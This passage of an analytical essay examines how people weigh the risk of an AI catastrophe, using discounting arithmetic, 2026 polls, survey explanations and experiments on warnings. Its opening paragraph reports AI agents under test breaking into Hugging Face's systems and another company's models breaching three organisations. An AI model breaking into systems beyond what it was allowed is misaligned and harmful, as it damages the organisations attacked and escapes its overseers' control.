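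Some harm from AI has already happened. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR later reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack. In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests it had misconfigured. People who had heard of these break-ins were judging a danger that was already partly present, though none of the break-ins was a catastrophe.

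### Who would die

In the American surveys of the 1990s, respondents considered programmes that would save strangers' lives at some later date. But an AI catastrophe in 25 years would kill many people who are alive today. About 130 million people are born each year, or about 3.3 billion over 25 years, so if the world's population stayed at 8 billion, roughly 60% of the people alive then would already be alive now. A respondent aged 40 would be 65, and her children would be adults.

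If people favour the present mainly because they feel closer to the living, they should care much more about a catastrophe in 25 years than about one in 100 years, when almost everyone alive will have been born after today. They should also care more about the nearer catastrophe than the surveys suggest, because respondents were not told that they and their families would be among the dead.

### The weight of a discounted AI risk

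Let D be the number of deaths, p the probability of the catastrophe, and N the number of later lives that a person judges equal to one life now. The catastrophe then weighs as much as

W = p × D / N

deaths today. At the American medians, N is 6 for a delay of 25 years and 45 for a delay of 100 years. The table applies the medians to the deaths of 8 billion people.

| Years until the catastrophe | Equivalent deaths now, if certain | Equivalent deaths now, at a 1% risk |
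|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 billion | 80 million |
| 5 | 3.5 billion | 35 million |
| 10 | 2.7 billion | 27 million |
| 25 | 1.3 billion | 13 million |
| 50 | 730 million | 7.3 million |
| 100 | 180 million | 1.8 million |

Even a 1% risk a century away weighs more than a year of road deaths worldwide (about 1.2 million), so discounting at these rates can't by itself explain why people give the risk low priority. It also can't explain why the median American requires a likelihood of 30%, since a 30% risk of 8 billion deaths in 100 years weighs about as much as 53 million deaths now.

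Discounting can still decide a close choice. Suppose a programme would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe from 1% to 0.99%, saving 800,000 lives on average. Those lives would count as much as about 133,000 lives now if the catastrophe is 25 years away, and about 18,000 if it is 100 years away. If an equally expensive programme would save 50,000 people this year, a voter would choose the AI programme in the first case and the other programme in the second.

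The much higher Swedish discount rates support the argument better. At 25% a year over 20 years, a 1% risk of extinction counts as much as about 920,000 deaths now, and at 8% a year over a century it counts as much as about 36,000. Someone with those rates could reasonably rank a 1% risk below road safety. But the median American in an earlier Rethink Priorities survey put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 15%, which would make both figures 15 times larger.

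Beliefs about the probability of extinction matter far more than discounting. The Forecasting Research Institute got two median estimates of extinction risk from the same people, 5% and one in 15 million. These differ by a factor of 750,000, while discounting deaths for a century's delay changes their weight by a factor of 45. At one in 15 million, extinction causes about 530 expected deaths, so someone who believes that figure can rank extinction low without discounting the future.

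Uncertainty about the date also weakens the argument, because the weight of a death falls fastest in the early years. Suppose a catastrophe is equally likely to come in 10 years or in 50. A death in 10 years has a third of the weight of a death now, and a death in 50 years has an eleventh, so the average weight is about 21%. A death that is certain to come in 25 years has a weight of only 17%, even though 25 years is sooner than the average date of 30 years. A person who thinks AGI will probably arrive around 2050, but might arrive by 2030, should give the risk more weight than if they were sure of 2050.

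The table's figures are too high as a description of what people feel, because they apply answers about small life-saving programmes to the whole of humanity. The formula assumes that respondents would treat 8 billion deaths as 80 million times as bad as the 100 deaths in the survey question, but people's answers usually rise much less than in proportion to the number of lives. Most of the 8 billion are also not Americans, and respondents may care less about foreigners.

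Other problems make the figures too low. The table counts only deaths and leaves out the generations that extinction would prevent. Many respondents also wanted more later lives because they expected technology to save people anyway. The 1% already allows for the chance that humanity avoids the catastrophe, so the table partly counts the same thing twice. The table is useful for testing the argument, but not for predicting how an American would judge AI.

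### What people told pollsters in 2026

If people discounted later deaths when deciding how much AI policy to support, polls should show that those who expect a catastrophe later want less done about it. Few pollsters ask about the date. In the largest recent polls, they ask whether people worry about AI ending humanity, usually with no time limit.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI as a threat to human survival. Two weeks earlier, Public First had polled 2,064 adults for the news outlet Politico. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17% of them thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Politico's summary, quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans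 Fear AI Could End Humanity*, was that AI could do this "one day". Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), in the magazine The Argument, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed between 29 May and 3 June thought human extinction from AI was likely.

| Poll | What people judged | Time window | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Their concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | The future, no date | 73% concerned |
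| Public First for Politico | The risk that AI will destroy humanity | "One day" | 63% saw at least a moderate risk |
| Jain | Whether extinction because of AI is likely | None reported | 27% said likely |

The wording probably explains much of the difference between 73% and 27%. Someone can be concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival and still think this is very unlikely. Questions about concern are also ambiguous, because people may report how bad the outcome would be or how much they worry about it given its probability. In the Politico poll, the share falls from 63% to 37% when people who saw only a moderate risk are excluded.

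Support for regulation is high when pollsters ask about it separately. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. When asked about the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. In the Politico poll, which had a simpler choice, 48% favoured a pause and 31% wanted development to continue. An earlier Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025.

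People want other things from AI besides safety. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China, but they also wanted development to slow down. A government would probably struggle to do both without an agreement with China, so the answers are better evidence of people's worries than of which policy they would choose.

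AI ranks low when people have to compare it with other issues. Jain reports that only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, while 25% thought extinction from AI likely but did not name it. Only about 2% both thought extinction likely and named AI. So more than nine in ten of the voters who expected extinction put at least two other issues ahead of AI, and most of those who did name AI had some other reason, such as jobs.

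Discounting at the American rates can't explain this. If "likely" means at least a 50% chance, extinction a century away would count as much as about 89 million deaths now. The voters may not hold the belief firmly, or may doubt that their vote could affect the outcome. They may also have been naming the issues on which they judge politicians, such as prices or healthcare. The survey took place before the Hugging Face break-in and September's warnings from AI companies, so more voters may rank AI highly now.

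People rank AI low even among causes of extinction. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked 1,452 British adults to list three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years". An estimated 9% of the public would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, and 37% for pandemics. In an earlier YouGov poll that gave people a list of causes, 17% picked AI, so some people find the danger plausible only when someone mentions it. In YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*, the share who picked AI from a list ranged from 9% to 16% across countries, compared with 53% to 65% for nuclear war.

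All of the causes in the British survey had the same 100-year window, so a general tendency to discount the next century can't explain why nuclear weapons came so far ahead of AI, unless people think nuclear war would come much sooner. People also know that nuclear weapons can destroy cities, whereas they have to imagine how AI would kill everyone.

Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence against the link between worry and policy support. Respondents in its first round supported six AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Making a catastrophe seem nearer or more important may therefore not add much support. Worry might still affect how strongly people support a policy, or whether they would vote based on it. The effect on voting seems doubtful, though, since American voters rewarded disaster relief but not preparedness.

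### Why some people rejected a warning

In 2023 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. It then asked a new sample of 1,101 people to explain their answers. Its *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the reasons given by the 342 who disagreed.

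| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of it | 5% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |

Of the reasons people gave for disagreeing, "not yet" is the closest to discounting. Only 31% of the sample disagreed, so about 7% of everyone who answered gave this reason. One respondent wrote that any such risk was "years, decades, if not a century off". Some people who named other priorities also said those problems were more immediate, and 7.9% of those who disagreed gave both "not yet" and other priorities as reasons.

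But someone can say "not yet" without valuing later lives less. She may think society should wait until it knows what dangerous AI looks like, and that there will be time to act then. Rethink Priorities found it striking that many people thought nobody needed to worry about AI now simply because it could not yet cause extinction. That reasoning is about when to start work, and it fails if the work takes a long time.

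Several people also objected to the statement's comparison with nuclear war, saying that AI was a problem but not on that scale. They may have supported measures against it while rejecting the statement. Younger people were more likely than older people to say that other priorities mattered more (43.3% against 27.8%). Many of them mentioned climate change, another long-term problem, so this doesn't look like a general lack of interest in the future.

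People may not know why they hold their views, and may have invented these explanations when asked. The comments also date from 2023 and may be outdated. One respondent, for example, cited Siri's poor dictation as evidence that dangerous AI was far off.

### Experiments on warnings and dates

Some critics fear that warnings about extinction distract people from harm that AI already does, such as spreading misinformation or repeating social biases. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. The experiments randomly assigned each participant to read five news headlines about existential risks, five about immediate risks, five about benefits, or none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various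 outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact they would have.

Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about AI's immediate harms. In the second experiment, the rated impact of those harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after correction for the many hypotheses tested (p = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, it rose by 0.11, which could easily be chance.

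The finding covers what individuals worry about shortly after reading headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that the finding does not show whether talk of extinction changes what institutions fund and regulate. Even if voters can worry about both problems, a minister who can introduce only one bill has to choose between them.

Hoes and Gilardi also found that people rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones, and interpret this as greater concern with present harms. But the question covered only the next ten years, so someone who expects an AI catastrophe in 25 years should give it a low rating, however seriously she takes it. More surprisingly, participants rated the impact of existential and immediate risks about the same. If they had multiplied deaths by probability, extinction should have scored far higher than biased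 software, though a scale that stops at 10 leaves little room to express the difference.

In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to read that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, by 2030 or by 2060, or to read no forecast. If people discount the future and support policies accordingly, support should have been highest among those who read the earliest date. In general, nearer dates raised neither concern about job losses nor support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Reading any forecast did increase concern about unemployment, but it didn't change people's views on policy.

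The 2060 forecast even made people worry more about losing jobs within the next ten years than the 2026 forecast did, according to ScienceBlog. The researchers suspected that people found the imminent date harder to believe. This is a problem for any experiment that varies the date of a harm, because changing the date also changes how credible the forecast seems.

Losing a job is also very different from dying, and views on basic income may be too settled for one forecast to change. No published experiment seems to have varied the predicted date of an AI catastrophe. The closest evidence comes from pensions, where a 40-year delay did reduce support for a reform, especially among people who thought the government wasted money.

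### Competing advice on public messages

AI safety advocates disagree about what to emphasise to the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) recommends talking about present harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. It argues that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect the danger to their own lives. It reports that message tests on 1,063 people support this advice.

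Polls also support focusing on present harms. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about AI agents doing so on their own. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 41% about a technology ending the human race. But a campaign about jobs may win support for retraining, which does nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Concern about present harms may not lead people to support measures such as safety tests for the most powerful systems, so advocates would need to show that it does.

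Advocates could talk about the deaths of people now alive instead of human extinction. Most people in the extinction experiments thought that going from no catastrophe to billions of deaths was worse than going from billions of deaths to extinction. This message also doesn't depend on AI killing everybody, so it avoids an objection raised by nearly a quarter of those who disagreed with the 2023 statement. If a catastrophe came within 25 years, most of the victims would be people alive today. No study here has tested this message for AI, and it could fail if people do avoid thinking about death.

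The case for talking about the lost future rests on an experiment in which describing a long and wonderful future more than tripled the share of people who called extinction uniquely bad. But the experiment didn't measure whether people would pay to prevent extinction, and people tend to distrust those who put the far future first. The message may also work differently for AI than for an asteroid. CBS News found that most Americans think AI can lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs, so describing a wonderful future might make some of them want AI sooner.

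How convincing a warning is also depends on who gives it. Engagious found that warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Political differences have also grown. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. Both groups face the same future, so politics and trust are more likely explanations for the gap than a difference in how heavily they discount that future.

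For people who say "not yet", Rethink Priorities suggests explaining why preparation must start early, which doesn't require convincing them that dangerous AI is close. The job-loss experiment provides some evidence for this approach, since a nearer date did not increase support for policies and may have been less believable. If safety standards took ten years to write and enforce, a government that started in 2040 would finish in 2050, the experts' median date for AGI, and would be too late if AGI came sooner.
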